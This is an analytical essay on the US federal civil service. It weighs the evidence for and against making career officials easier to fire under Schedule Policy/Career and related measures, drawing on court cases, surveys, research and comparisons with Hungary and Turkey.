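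In June 2026 the Federal Circuit, which reviews MSPB's decisions, agreed that all its judges, not the usual panel of three, would hear a challenge to Article II firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) said in August that in the autumn the court would take up the firing of two immigration judges. The court's ruling will matter more than those of individual district judges because MSPB has to follow it nationwide.

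Comans found another way into court. She first appealed to MSPB, where the government argued that the board had no power over an Article II firing. When she sued in district court, the government argued that she should have gone to MSPB. Nachmanoff rejected the second argument in April 2026. He reasoned that the statute gives MSPB jurisdiction over removals "taken under" the statute's provisions, and the government had insisted that it did not remove Comans under those provisions. Furman reached the same conclusion in Comey's case two weeks later.

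This argument works only because the government relied on Article II alone. If the government also alleged misconduct under the statute in a future letter, a judge could send the official back to the MSPB.

Employees also argue that they should not have to use a complaint system that no longer works as Congress intended. In May 2026, the Supreme Court overturned a ruling based on this argument in the dispute over immigration judges' public speeches, but only because neither side had raised the argument. Other employees can still raise it, but Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett have already rejected it. They wrote that the president's removals had changed conditions but not the statute, which courts must still apply.

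### The condition of MSPB and OSC

When Congress created MSPB in 1978, it allowed the president to remove the board's members only for cause. Trump removed one member, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and for several months the board had too few members to decide appeals. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove board members. The Supreme Court declined to hear Harris's appeal the day after it decided *Slaughter*, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands.

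The president can now dismiss at will the MSPB members who decide officials' appeals. The lawyers who draft the board's decisions can also be dismissed at will, because the administration has moved them into Schedule Policy/Career. Baker and colleagues add that the agency no longer calls itself "independent" in its public descriptions. An employee therefore has less reason to trust the board's decisions than when the president needed cause to remove its members. None of this proves that a member has decided a case out of fear, and the members may sincerely agree with the president's view of Article II.

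OSC lost its independence earlier. Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the statute required cause for removal. A judge put Dellinger back in office for a few weeks while his lawsuit continued. In that time OSC investigated the dismissals of probationary employees, concluded that many were probably illegal, and persuaded MSPB to suspend several thousand of them at the Department of Agriculture. An appeals court then allowed Dellinger's removal, and he gave up the case in March. In April, under new leadership, OSC dropped its remaining complaints about the probationary dismissals.

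OSC's power to ask for a suspension is the only one in the system that can quickly stop a large number of dismissals, but its use depends on who leads the office. The new leadership chose not to use it, although the statute that grants it did not change between March and April.

### Schedule G

The government hired only about one person for every five who left in 2025, so most of their jobs stayed empty. Two measures affect who gets the jobs it does fill.

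Trump created Schedule G on 17 July 2025. The White House's *Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* describes it as filling a gap, because Schedule C covered political appointees in "confidential or policy-determining" jobs but no schedule covered those in "policy-making or policy-advocating" jobs. In practice these categories overlap, so the order's main effect is to give the administration another way to add political appointees, and it sets no limit on their number.

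Unlike converted career officials, people in Schedule G are supposed to resign when the president leaves. The order puts a policy-making job in Schedule G if the White House personnel office has to approve the appointment. The White House can therefore influence whether a job is political by deciding whether to require its approval for the appointment.

Agencies can use Schedule G to reassign the work of career officials who have left, though it does not itself remove anyone. For example, if the supervisor of regulatory analysts accepted the resignation offer, her agency could leave her post vacant and have a Schedule G appointee oversee the drafting of regulations. The appointee would have no protection against dismissal, and both of them would be gone by the time the next administration took office.

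The order specifically requires the Department of Veterans Affairs, when filling these jobs, to consider whether candidates would be "suitable exponents of the President's policies", but to ignore their political affiliation and activity. In principle, a candidate who has never voted for the president could pass that test. But it would be hard for a rejected candidate to show that her politics were the reason, since past political work is also evidence of how well someone would promote a policy. The order does not ban other departments from considering affiliation.

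### The essay on the president's orders

In May 2025, OPM introduced a hiring plan that covered much more of the career workforce, including many junior posts. It required advertisements for jobs at GS-5 and above to include four essay questions. One asked applicants to explain how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy ..." and to identify the initiatives they found significant.

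Three unions sued over the question in November 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, they argued that it violated the First Amendment by making applicants declare support for the president's agenda or risk not getting the job. They also claimed that OPM had failed to justify the question and had breached the Privacy Act, which restricts government records of people's political expression. Under the plan, politically appointed agency leaders could review the answers.

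The unions relied on a series of Supreme Court decisions, from *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) to *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), which generally forbid the government to hire or dismiss people because of their party unless party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for the job. The government has a reasonable interest in whether applicants will carry out lawful policies they dislike, and it could ask them that directly. An accountant or a laboratory technician can do her job well without favouring any executive order, and an applicant who opposes all of them has to either pretend to favour one or reveal her opposition.

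Judge O'Toole, who had let the resignation offer proceed in 2025, blocked the essay question in September 2026. OPM argues that merit hiring removes the motive for political dismissals under Schedule Policy/Career. That argument is much weaker if the people choosing the replacements can read what each applicant thinks of the president's orders.

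## Whether easier dismissal makes government more accountable or more effective

Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career claim that officials will follow the elected president more faithfully if he can have them fired, and that agencies will do better work if they can remove poor performers quickly. These two claims need separate evidence, because an official can carry out every instruction promptly and still do the work badly.

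### The case for presidential control

In its final rule, OPM reasons that the president is the only person with executive power who answers to the voters, so career officials who shape policy do so on his behalf. Congress has spread that work across hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions, far more than a president and his agency heads can check. The House Republican Policy Committee points out that only the political appointees, a tiny share of the workforce, answer directly to the administration. Voters cannot remove a career official who quietly fails to carry out a policy they voted for.

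Writing for Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that favours limited government, Bannan (2026) argues in *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published* that career staff whom nobody can remove for insubordination amount to a "Fourth Branch" of government. Bannan adds that Congress and the Supreme Court would still oversee a president who had full control of his staff.

OPM also argues that an ambitious career official may do better by serving her agency's interests than the president's. Other career officials largely decide whether she gets promoted, and her working relationships with them outlast any one president. OPM cites the economist William Niskanen, who argued in 1971 that bureaucrats try to enlarge their agency's budget whether or not the public benefits. In OPM's view, the power to dismiss such officials gives them a reason to put the president's interests first.

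This argument is strongest where the law leaves a choice to the president. If he wants fewer new regulations, the GS-15 supervisor of regulatory analysts has no mandate of her own to write more. It is weaker where Congress has already made the choice, for example by setting a deadline for a safety rule, because members of Congress were elected too. OPM accepts that officials must act within existing law. But since the supervisor's position was converted, the people she may have annoyed decide, in doubtful cases, whether she was following the law or obstructing the president.

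### Examples of obstruction

In its 2025 proposal, OPM argued that the dismissal procedures "empower career employees to insert partisan or personal preferences into their official duties". It accepted that most employees do not do this, but claimed that a significant minority obstruct policies they dislike, and offered several kinds of evidence.

The best-supported example comes from the Department of Education. Sherk's *Tales from the Swamp* says career staff there were unwilling to give real help drafting regulations during Trump's first term, so political appointees had to write most of the department's rule on Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. The department confirmed this account in its comment on OPM's proposal. Trump's appointees were running the department again by then, so the confirmation comes from one side of the dispute, but it is specific and on the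 record.

Other cases involve open refusal. In March 2025, staff at the US African Development Foundation would not let employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, into their building. The Federal Labor Relations Authority criticised one of its career regional directors for "willful noncompliance" with an earlier order. OPM places the director's noncompliance in Trump's first term, but the decisions it cites are from 2022, when Joe Biden was president.

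Much of the remaining evidence is weaker. Some of it is officials' predictions of what they or their colleagues would do, including a secretly recorded White House employee's description of how career staff "slow-walk" work they dislike. OPM replies that it is normal to take precautions when people announce their intentions. That is fair, but a boast to a stranger is poor evidence of how often staff actually do this. Other examples are not clearly obstruction. OPM cites a 2017 Bloomberg article in which staff at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration kept issuing reports at odds with the administration's policies. One commenter answered that the article described people meeting legal requirements or giving candid advice. A scientist who publishes an unwelcome finding is not disobeying anyone unless someone with the authority to forbid it has done so.

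Academic work supports both sides. The political scientist B. Dan Wood found in 1988 that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of clean-air rules had moved against the Reagan administration's wishes. Critics of OPM's rule noted that the EPA had no Senate-confirmed head at the time, and OPM replied that the EPA had an acting head. Marissa Golden's book *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000) describes both compliance and resistance among career officials under Reagan. The critics cite its evidence of compliance, while OPM cites its evidence of leaks.

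In the most important objection, a commenter pointed out that OPM had not identified a single case in which an agency confronted an obstructive official and found that it could not act under the existing procedures. OPM answered that widespread resistance proves the existing tools do not work. That does not follow, because resistance could also persist if managers never tried to punish it or never noticed it, and making dismissal easier would not help them notice it.

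Agencies could already charge an employee with misconduct under chapter 75 for refusing a lawful instruction. Slow or half-hearted work is much harder to prove, so the schedule makes the most difference in those cases. They are also the cases in which an appointee can most easily mistake careful work for sabotage.

### Where the survey figures come from

The White House bases the June 2026 order's claim about poor performance on three survey figures. The first two are the share of supervisors who believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct and the share who believe they could remove a serious underperformer. The third is that two-thirds of senior executives report that their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers.

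The order cites no sources, but OPM's rule attributes the first two figures to a research brief that MSPB published in 2019. The exact figures are from MSPB's 2016 survey of federal employees, in which 41 per cent of supervisors were confident that they could remove an employee for misconduct and 26 per cent were confident that they could remove one for poor performance. The survey was therefore ten years old when the president signed the order. The third figure probably comes from a survey of the Senior Executive Service by researchers at Vanderbilt and Princeton, which OPM also cites.

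Supervisors' confidence matters because a supervisor who expects to lose will not start a case, but it does not show how often attempts to remove someone fail. The first two figures also cover supervisors throughout the government, whose subordinates mostly rank far below the GS-15 officials who make up most of the June list.

The third figure is more relevant because it concerns managers, but it does not fit the order's explanation very well. Agencies can generally move a manager to another job at the same grade without using chapter 75, and OPM itself notes that agency heads can reassign senior executives at will. If agencies rarely reassign bad managers either, the difficulty of dismissing them cannot be the whole reason.

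OPM also cites its Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey. Depending on the year, between 25 and 42 per cent of respondents have agreed that their work unit takes steps to deal with a poor performer who cannot or will not improve. At the Department of Health and Human Services, 30 per cent of employees reported in 2024 that poor performers in their unit typically stayed and kept underperforming. The department, which has about 90,000 employees, dismissed five tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal year 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024.

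These numbers are hard to defend. Even if many poor performers resigned before their agency could dismiss them, seven dismissals in a workforce of that size suggest that managers have largely given up on the formal process. But the survey does not measure how many poor performers there are, since one bad analyst in a team of ten gives nine colleagues a reason to report a problem. In the same year's government-wide survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought that their unit produced high-quality work always or most of the time, and 3 per cent thought that it rarely or never did.

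Officials who handle dismissals are less critical of employees' rights than OPM suggests. In a survey reported in 2015, MSPB asked officials who propose or decide disciplinary cases whether federal employees have too many rights. Thirty-five per cent agreed, 42 per cent were neutral and 23 per cent disagreed. OPM emphasises how few disagreed, but nearly two-thirds were neutral or disagreed.

OPM's most detailed case study is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. An outside investigation in 2024 found widespread sexual misconduct there, including by senior executives. The agency tended to move offenders to other jobs instead of firing them, and one senior supervisor told the investigators that "we are so risk averse we can't do anything". The investigators listed fear of litigation among ten root causes. At-will employment would remove some of that fear, but converted employees can still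 bring discrimination claims.

### Political disagreement and performance in federal agencies

None of these surveys measures whether an agency's work gets better or worse when politicians have more control over its staff. Two studies of the federal government come closer.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to study the officers who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer's results under presidents of different parties, for example a registered Democrat's under Barack Obama and then Donald Trump. This ruled out lasting differences between officers as an explanation. When an officer and the president were from opposing parties, cost overruns were about 8 per cent larger and delays were longer. The economists found evidence that low morale was the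 likely cause.

This study is the best evidence that political disagreement among career staff costs the public money, and it concerns a kind of work common on the June list. It supports the schedule less than it first appears to. Making a demoralised officer easier to fire may not restore her enthusiasm for the job. An administration could avoid the extra costs by replacing her with a member of its own party, but the schedule's rules forbid that. The study also did not compare the cost of keeping a demoralised officer with the cost of losing an experienced one.

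David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used the grades that the White House budget office under George W. Bush had given federal programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis found that programmes got lower grades when a political appointee ran the bureau than when a career official did. The appointees had more education on average and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the grades. Career officials had more experience in the bureau and more time in the post, and both were related to the grades.

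An administration might send appointees to bureaus that are already in trouble, which would make the appointees look worse than they are. And Schedule Policy/Career does not turn its members into appointees, because agencies still have to hire on merit. Lewis's results are therefore relevant to the schedule mainly for what they show about experience. They give reason to expect worse performance only if converted officials leave sooner than they did before, either because they are dismissed or because they want a safer job. Their agencies would then lose the experience that made career managers better.

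### States that adopted at-will employment

More than 20 US states have made some or all of their employees at-will, and OPM treats their experience as its best evidence that the schedule will do no harm. Georgia did this for everyone it hired after mid-1996. Florida did it in 2001 for about 16,000 managers and supervisors, the closest parallel to the federal schedule.

The numbers in OPM's rule are based on the opinions of human resources directors in Mississippi's state government, which adopted at-will employment for part of its workforce.

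| Statement about at-will employment | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Makes employees more responsive to administrators' goals | 60% | 17% |
| Motivates employees to perform | 56% | 20% |
| Makes agencies more efficient | 53% | 27% |
| Dismissals were for good cause | 86% | 5% |
| Dismissed employees had performed poorly | 82% | 5% |

OPM takes the figures from a 2022 report that Sherk co-wrote for the America First Policy Institute. The directors know their agencies well, but they also help carry out the dismissals they are judging, and few people would call their own office's decisions arbitrary. The survey also does not measure what agencies produced before and after the change.

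Human resources staff in Georgia have been less positive. Battaglio and Condrey surveyed them for *Reforming Public Management* (2009) and found that at-will employment may undermine the trust between employees and managers that agencies need to work well. Texas state employees also work at will, and research there has relied heavily on the views of personnel directors too.

In 2024, OPM gave weight to a survey in which some employees were unhappy with their state's reforms. In 2026, it decided this had been an error, on the grounds that employees think about their own benefits while personnel directors see the whole enterprise. Both groups have an interest in the answer, so neither group's survey can settle whether the reforms worked.

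OPM makes a better point about patronage. It notes that opponents of the rule, who had every reason to look, produced no evidence that any of these states had gone back to rewarding political supporters with jobs. The rule also relies on a report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that judged the state reforms a success. In *Trump's Schedule F Rule Finalized*, the public administration scholar Moynihan writes that he and the Partnership for Public Service examined the report's evidence and found it did not hold up. At most, the state studies support the claim that at-will employment can exist without a spoils system. They do not establish that it improves services, and a state whose governor left personnel decisions to managers may be a poor guide to an administration that wants more control over those decisions.

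### What happens when officials turn over

Studies with better measures of performance come from other countries. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco examined Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly won or lost an election. Such towns are otherwise much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the change of party. New parties replaced many municipal staff, including staff in schools. Test scores in those schools were lower by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small but real loss. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect.

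Brazilian mayors can fill many posts with supporters, which federal agencies are not allowed to do under Schedule Policy/Career. The study therefore shows what could go wrong if agencies dismissed officials to make room for supporters, but it provides little evidence about what happens if they use the power to dismiss sparingly.

American history offers some support for OPM's view that hiring rules take away most of the motive for political dismissals. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) tracks the spread of the Pendleton Act's hiring rules through city post offices. Offices that came under the rules made fewer delivery errors and became more productive, with the largest gains in election years, when the rules reduced turnover. Postal workers then had nothing like a modern right of appeal, so merit hiring seems to have achieved a good deal without one. But the benefit came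 partly from keeping experienced people through a change of government, and the June order makes it easier to remove such people.

### The federal workforce since 2025

Nobody has yet measured the effect of Schedule Policy/Career itself, because the first conversions are only six months old.

Research on the 2025 departures has focused more on who left than on how services were affected. Moynihan cites work by Don Kettl, another scholar of public administration, who found that the cuts fell most heavily on the lower grades and the Senior Executive Service. A larger share of the officials in between, including those at GS-15, stayed, and these are the people the schedule now makes easier to fire.

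There are a few signs that the prospect of conversion drove some of them out. E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* draws on anonymous interviews with 11 federal employees in June 2026. One, at the Environmental Protection Agency, recalled supervisors who had left in 2025 to avoid losing their protections. This is an anecdote from one agency, but it fits a worry that follows from Lewis's research, since people with long experience often have other jobs to go to or a pension to draw.

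It will be hard to find out whether the schedule improves performance. OPM based much of its case for the rule on the Viewpoint Survey, but had stopped conducting it by February 2026, during Trump's second term, according to Moynihan. He believes the administration expected bad results. Without the survey, the government no longer has the data to show whether employees think their agencies have become better at dealing with poor performers.

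### Whether agencies could act faster and keep the appeal

Few critics defend the existing procedures. The Senior Executives Association (2026), which represents career leaders, supports clearer standards and quicker action against poor performers, but objects that the June order removes protections "without putting credible, enforceable alternatives in their place". It wants the government to publish its criteria for converting jobs, document the reasons for each conversion and let affected employees seek a review. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, argues in *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* that the administration "fundamentally misdiagnosed the problem".

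Many commenters on OPM's rule proposed remedies that would not change the outside appeal, such as training managers, giving them better support from their leaders and staffing personnel offices properly. One cited a 2019 report that criticised the Department of Homeland Security for failing to resource and oversee its disciplinary programme. A group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, many of them managers, wrote that misconduct cases are quick and easy to prove, but performance cases are not. If they are right, Congress could fix the chapter 43 procedure for performance cases without changing the procedure for misconduct.

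OPM replies that reports have recommended better training for decades, with little effect. It argues that the procedures themselves created the culture of avoidance, so teaching managers to use them will do little to change that culture, although OPM has introduced a training programme. OPM also cites agencies that said they need the new power. The Departments of Transportation and Education, for instance, described moving problem employees to other jobs because they feared litigation or long procedures.

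The first answer is the strongest. If training alone could solve the problem, it probably would have by now. The third is weaker because the president's own appointees lead these agencies.

The two sides also disagree about how much delay the appeal causes. One commenter noted that MSPB's judges took an average of 130 days to decide a case in fiscal year 2024. OPM replied that this average leaves out further appeals to the full board or the Federal Circuit, and that the board has often had too few members to decide cases. Those shortages did cause long delays, but they are a reason to fill the board's seats, and the president helped cause one in 2025 by removing a member.

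Moynihan and Bednar both sent OPM summaries of the research on politicisation. In his 42-page summary, Moynihan argued that job protection reduces turnover, encourages officials to invest in skills useful only in government, and makes them more willing to report that a programme is failing. OPM described these arguments in its rule but answered a different one, insisting that the schedule would not bring back the spoils system or lead to mass firings. Moynihan complains that OPM never rebutted the research, and Bednar has called the rule's own use of political science a "bastardization". Judging by the passages Moynihan quotes, his complaint is justified, because a policy that avoids patronage completely can still cause the government to lose experienced staff.

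Elsewhere in the rule, OPM gives a reason not to expect such losses: a president has a strong interest in keeping capable officials because he needs them to carry out his agenda. This argument holds only if the president can tell which officials are capable. The mass dismissals of probationary employees in early 2025, made without assessing their work, showed how badly dismissals can go when capable employees aren't identified first. OPM's instruction to judge converted employees individually should make a repeat less likely.

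Candour is harder to protect with an instruction. Suppose the supervisor of regulatory analysts thinks that a draft rule will fail in court. If she warns the appointee who wants it, she may save the agency a year of wasted work, but he may take the warning as resistance. The Senior Executives Association expects officials in her position to speak up less. OPM answers that nothing in the rule authorises discipline for "good-faith professional advice". But the appointee decides whether she gave her advice in good faith.

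The administration's July 2026 proposal, issued by OPM and MSPB, would speed up dismissals by shortening improvement periods and loosening the test for penalties, but employees outside the schedule could still appeal to the board. If the proposal takes effect, agencies could compare how quickly they remove poor performers inside and outside the schedule, and how many good performers leave each group. A small difference in speed would mean that appeals had never been the main obstacle to dismissal.

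## How the power to fire weakens officials who can block unlawful acts

When an appointee can fire an official at will, her power to block an unlawful act can fail in two ways. He can replace her with someone who will approve the act, or she may approve it herself because she knows he can replace her. The second is much harder to detect because it can happen without anyone leaving a job.

### A model with five sign-offs

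A small model shows how strong the two effects could be. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Suppose an unlawful act needs sign-offs from five officials, who decide independently, and one refusal stops it. If each official refuses with probability 0.3, the chance that all five sign is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The officials therefore stop the act about five times in six, even though each one signs 70 per cent of the time.

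If the appointee can replace each refuser once, with someone who is also 30 per cent likely to refuse, a sign-off fails only if both people refuse. That happens 9 per cent of the time, so the act gets all five sign-offs with probability 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent. If the appointee cannot replace anyone, but fear cuts each official's chance of refusing to 10 per cent, the act passes 59 per cent of the time. With both effects, only 1 per cent of sign-offs fail and the act passes 95 per cent of the time.

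| | Chance that one sign-off fails | Chance that the act passes | Chance that at least one official refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 30% | 17% | 83% |
| Replacement only | 9% | 62% | 83% |
| Fear only | 10% | 59% | 41% |
| Both | 1% | 95% | 41% |

When both effects operate, the act almost always goes through, yet in 59 per cent of attempts (last column) nobody refuses, so the appointee has no one to dismiss. Six months without a publicly known dismissal under Schedule Policy/Career is therefore consistent with either a strong deterrent effect or none.

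### Where the model fails

Real officials do not decide independently, because they see the same facts and often rely on the same legal advice. If all five always agreed with each other, the act would pass 70 per cent of the time even without replacements, and requiring five signatures would protect the public no better than requiring one.

The chance of refusal also depends on the act. If an act is so plainly illegal that each official has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing even if the appointee replaces each refuser once. The power to fire matters more when officials could persuade themselves that the act is lawful, or when the appointee can keep replacing people. In the original example, a second round of replacements raises the act's chance of passing from 62 to 87 per cent.

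Two other assumptions bias the model in opposite directions. It draws each replacement from the same pool as the person who refused, which understates the effect of replacement, because an appointee would look for someone more willing and the newcomer would know why the job was vacant. (An AI system in the job might refuse at a different rate again.) The model also assumes that replacement is immediate and has no drawbacks for the appointee. This overstates the effect, since a dismissal takes time, attracts attention and can turn the dismissed official into a witness.

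The model also assumes that the act needs these five people in particular. Sometimes an agency can simply ask someone else.

### David Lebryk and the Treasury payments

In January 2025 David Lebryk was the Treasury's most senior career official, responsible for a system that pays out about $6 trillion a year. He also led the department for eight days while it waited for a new secretary. In an interview for NPR's *Federal employee of the year awarded to retired Treasury Department official* (2025), he recalled that people wanted to stop certain payments and gain access to the payment systems, which hold bank details and Social Security numbers. He considered the requests unwise and illegal, and refused. Nobody fired him, but he concluded that he had to leave, and he retired.

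Lebryk would not name the people who asked. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) linked his retirement to a request for access from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and Tom Krause, a software executive working at the Treasury. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that DOGE's associates had full access to the payment system after Lebryk left. The Treasury told NPR that he had mischaracterised the events, but gave no details.

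Judges soon restored part of the check. One limited DOGE's access to two people, Krause and a colleague, who could read the data but not change it. Another blocked DOGE's access until the court knew more about what DOGE staff were doing there, as Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity* reports.

Lebryk was replaced without being dismissed, 16 months before the first conversions. His legal protection did not keep him in the job, because it restricted how the department could dismiss him, and the department never had to dismiss him. If he had stayed, the department could have reassigned him, as agencies can with senior executives. To fire him, it would have needed a charge it could support or an Article II letter. An official in Schedule Policy/Career who refuses to leave has less bargaining power.

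### Erez Reuveni and the unsigned brief

Erez Reuveni had worked at the Justice Department for nearly 15 years and defended the immigration policies of presidents from both parties. In March 2025 the department promoted him to acting deputy director of the office that handles immigration lawsuits. His account of the next three weeks is in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), a letter from his lawyers to Congress and two watchdogs.

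That month the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Maryland resident, to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden it to send him there. An immigration official admitted in a court declaration that this was an "administrative error", and Reuveni confirmed it at a hearing on 4 April. That night his superiors wanted him to sign an appeal brief arguing that Abrego Garcia belonged to a terrorist organisation and had therefore lost his protection. Reuveni objected that the record contained no evidence for this and that the law did not support the argument.

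At about 1.20 a.m. a superior told Reuveni by phone that he had accepted this responsibility with his new job. "I didn't sign up to lie," Reuveni replied. Another lawyer signed the brief, and the department filed it at 1.41 a.m. It put Reuveni on leave less than seven hours later and dismissed him on 11 April without notice.

The department found someone else to sign the brief within about 20 minutes, so it did not need to fire Reuveni to get it filed. Firing him could only punish him or influence other lawyers. When the department put him on leave, Attorney General Pam Bondi made the second purpose fairly plain by warning that any of its attorneys who failed to advocate zealously for the United States would "face consequences".

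A week earlier, Reuveni had achieved more by holding out. Soon after midnight on 29 March, he stopped his staff from filing a different brief because the Department of Homeland Security seemed to think that a nationwide court order protected only three people. According to the letter, two senior officials then agreed by phone that the order applied more widely, and he allowed the filing. The government still flew 17 people out of the country that weekend, which he believed violated the order. When he kept asking about it, a superior told him to use the phone instead of email where possible. Reuveni took this as an attempt to avoid records that the public could later request.

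The department argued that Reuveni had disobeyed a directive and failed to represent his client. That argument has some merit because government lawyers often have to argue positions they dislike, but they also have a duty not to mislead a judge. The two parties in the Senate disagree about the evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee minority's *Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni's Whistleblower Disclosure* (2025) presents his texts and emails as proof that he tried to make the government obey court orders. The committee's majority (2025) answered that summary passage by passage.

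Firing him also had a drawback for the administration. He could no longer refuse to sign anything, but he gave Congress a 27-page account of what he had seen.

Reuveni's firing was one of at least 162 Article II firings at the Justice Department by July 2026, according to Justice Connection (2026), a network of former department staff that filed a brief supporting two dismissed immigration judges. Some of the other firings it cites also came soon after an official objected. Michele Beckwith, the acting US attorney in Sacramento, warned a Border Patrol chief that a planned raid might violate court orders, and the White House fired her five and a half hours later. Joseph Tirrell, the department's ethics director, lost his job after repeated disputes with Bondi over which gifts she could accept.

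Justice Connection chose these cases to persuade a court and took them from press reports and the dismissed officials' allegations. The cases do not show what share of the 162 had blocked anything, and several of the officials in them had not. For example, the FBI director fired 12 agents for kneeling during a 2020 racial justice protest. The department's inspector general had found that the kneeling was not misconduct.

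### Whether officials still feel able to object

Individual cases cannot show how many officials now keep quiet, so the best available evidence is a Partnership for Public Service survey, answered by 11,083 federal employees in November and December 2025. Only 22.5 per cent were confident that they could report a suspected violation of a law or rule without retribution, compared with 71.9 per cent in OPM's survey the year before, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026). Confidence was similarly low in the two main immigration enforcement agencies, at 23 per cent in Customs and Border Protection and 18 per cent in Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

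FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissed the results because only about 0.5 per cent of the workforce had answered. The small share would not matter if the Partnership had picked the 11,000 people at random. But it could not sample randomly because OPM has the staff lists, and unhappy employees may have been more willing to respond. The Partnership also warns against comparing the results directly with OPM's earlier surveys.

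Still, if confidence had stayed at 71.9 per cent and self-selection explained the whole gap, employees without confidence would have had to be about nine times as likely to answer as employees with it. That is possible in a survey like this one, but it seems more likely that confidence fell somewhat.

The survey came before the first conversions, so any decline it shows reflects the dismissals, layoffs and threats of 2025, not the schedule itself. It also covered reporting wrongdoing, which an employee can do quietly, rather than refusing to sign, which exposes the employee more.

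Other research suggests that fear has changed more than the makeup of the workforce. The economists Fenizia and Makridis used Gallup's panel of workers and found that federal employees' attitudes had deteriorated, but that neither party's supporters were leaving at a higher rate. But their result covers the whole federal workforce, so a few hundred departures among officials who can block unlawful acts would barely affect it.

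### Hungary's dismissals without reasons

Hungary went further than the United States has. In July 2010, soon after Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament, a new law let government offices dismiss officials on two months' notice without giving a reason. The justification, much like OPM's, was that it had been practically impossible to remove people for bad conduct or lack of ability. Gyulavári and Kártyás (2018), in *Effective international enforcement of employee rights*, point out that the five-page bill offered no evidence for this claim. They believe the main aim was to replace officials in the central administration on a mass scale.

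Hungary's law still let dismissed officials sue, but that right was of little use. A woman known as K.M.C., who lost her job at an inspectorate in September 2010, did not go to court because her employer had given no reason that she could contest. In *K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that this had violated her right of access to a court.

Hungary's Constitutional Court had already annulled the provision in February 2011. The court accepted that parliament could make dismissal easier, but not that it could give superiors unlimited discretion. It reasoned that officials who risk their jobs cannot be expected "openly to stand up for their professional and legal position", and that this endangers the lawfulness of the government's decisions. The court inferred this deterrence effect from the officials' legal status and did not measure how they behaved.

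The ruling did little for the people already dismissed. According to Gyulavári and Kártyás, none of them could get their posts back, and only those who had sued within 30 days could get compensation. The court also left the provision in force until the end of May 2011, so offices could keep using it for another three and a half months. A new code in 2012 required reasons for dismissal again, but it accepted "loss of trust" as a reason. Petrovics (2025), in *The Hungarian Civil Service in the Context of International Trends*, finds that officials' jobs have kept getting less stable and that employers' discretion has grown.

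Officials who object to such changes can speak up or leave. *The illiberal transformation of government bureaucracies* (Boda and Hajnal, 2025) gives Brazil as an example of the first and Hungary as an example of the second.

### Turkey's dismissals by decree

Turkey's purge was far larger and harsher. After a failed coup on 15 July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency and began to dismiss officials by decree. Many learned that they had lost their jobs by reading lists that the government published. Most were suspected of ties to the Gülen movement, a religious network that the government blamed for the coup. The evidence against them could include an account at a certain bank or a child at a certain school, according to *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* by Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group of Turkish exiles. The government's own review commission recorded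 125,678 dismissals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Report on state of emergency moves released* (2019).

The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts, considered Turkey's declaration of emergency broadly in line with European standards. But it objected that the government dismissed people without citing verifiable evidence about each one, according to the Council of Europe's *Turkey* (2016).

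The Turkish government created the review commission in January 2017, under European pressure. The president and two of his ministers appointed five of its seven members. It accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, about 14 per cent. Some officials then went to court. Turkish Minute's *European rights court rules Turkey violated fair trial rights over post-coup dismissal* reports a case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkish judges had not effectively reviewed the dismissal either.

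Turkey dismissed officials after a coup attempt, a much more serious reason than slow drafting, and barred them from public service for life. Schedule Policy/Career has no comparable penalty. The two systems are more alike in who hears complaints. Turkish officials had to apply to a body whose members were mostly chosen by the government, and a US official converted to Schedule Policy/Career has to take a retaliation complaint to her own agency's general counsel.

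In both countries, a formal review process put hardly anyone back in office. The evidence from these countries does not show how often officials refused unlawful orders before and after the change.

### When officials block lawful policy

The same power also overcomes obstruction of lawful policies. Supporters of the schedule can point, for example, to Education Department staff who would not help to draft a regulation. In the same model, suppose that each of the five officials wrongly refuses a lawful act 5 per cent of the time. Only 77 per cent of lawful acts would then pass, and the president would have good reason to complain. If he could replace each official who refused once, almost 99 per cent would pass.

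How this compares with the danger depends partly on what share of the acts the administration attempts are unlawful. If it attempts 100 lawful acts for every unlawful one, replacing officials allows, on average, about 21 lawful acts and about half an unlawful one that the officials would have stopped. A supporter of the schedule could reasonably accept that. A critic could answer that a blocked policy can usually be tried again, whereas a person deported to a foreign prison may not come back.

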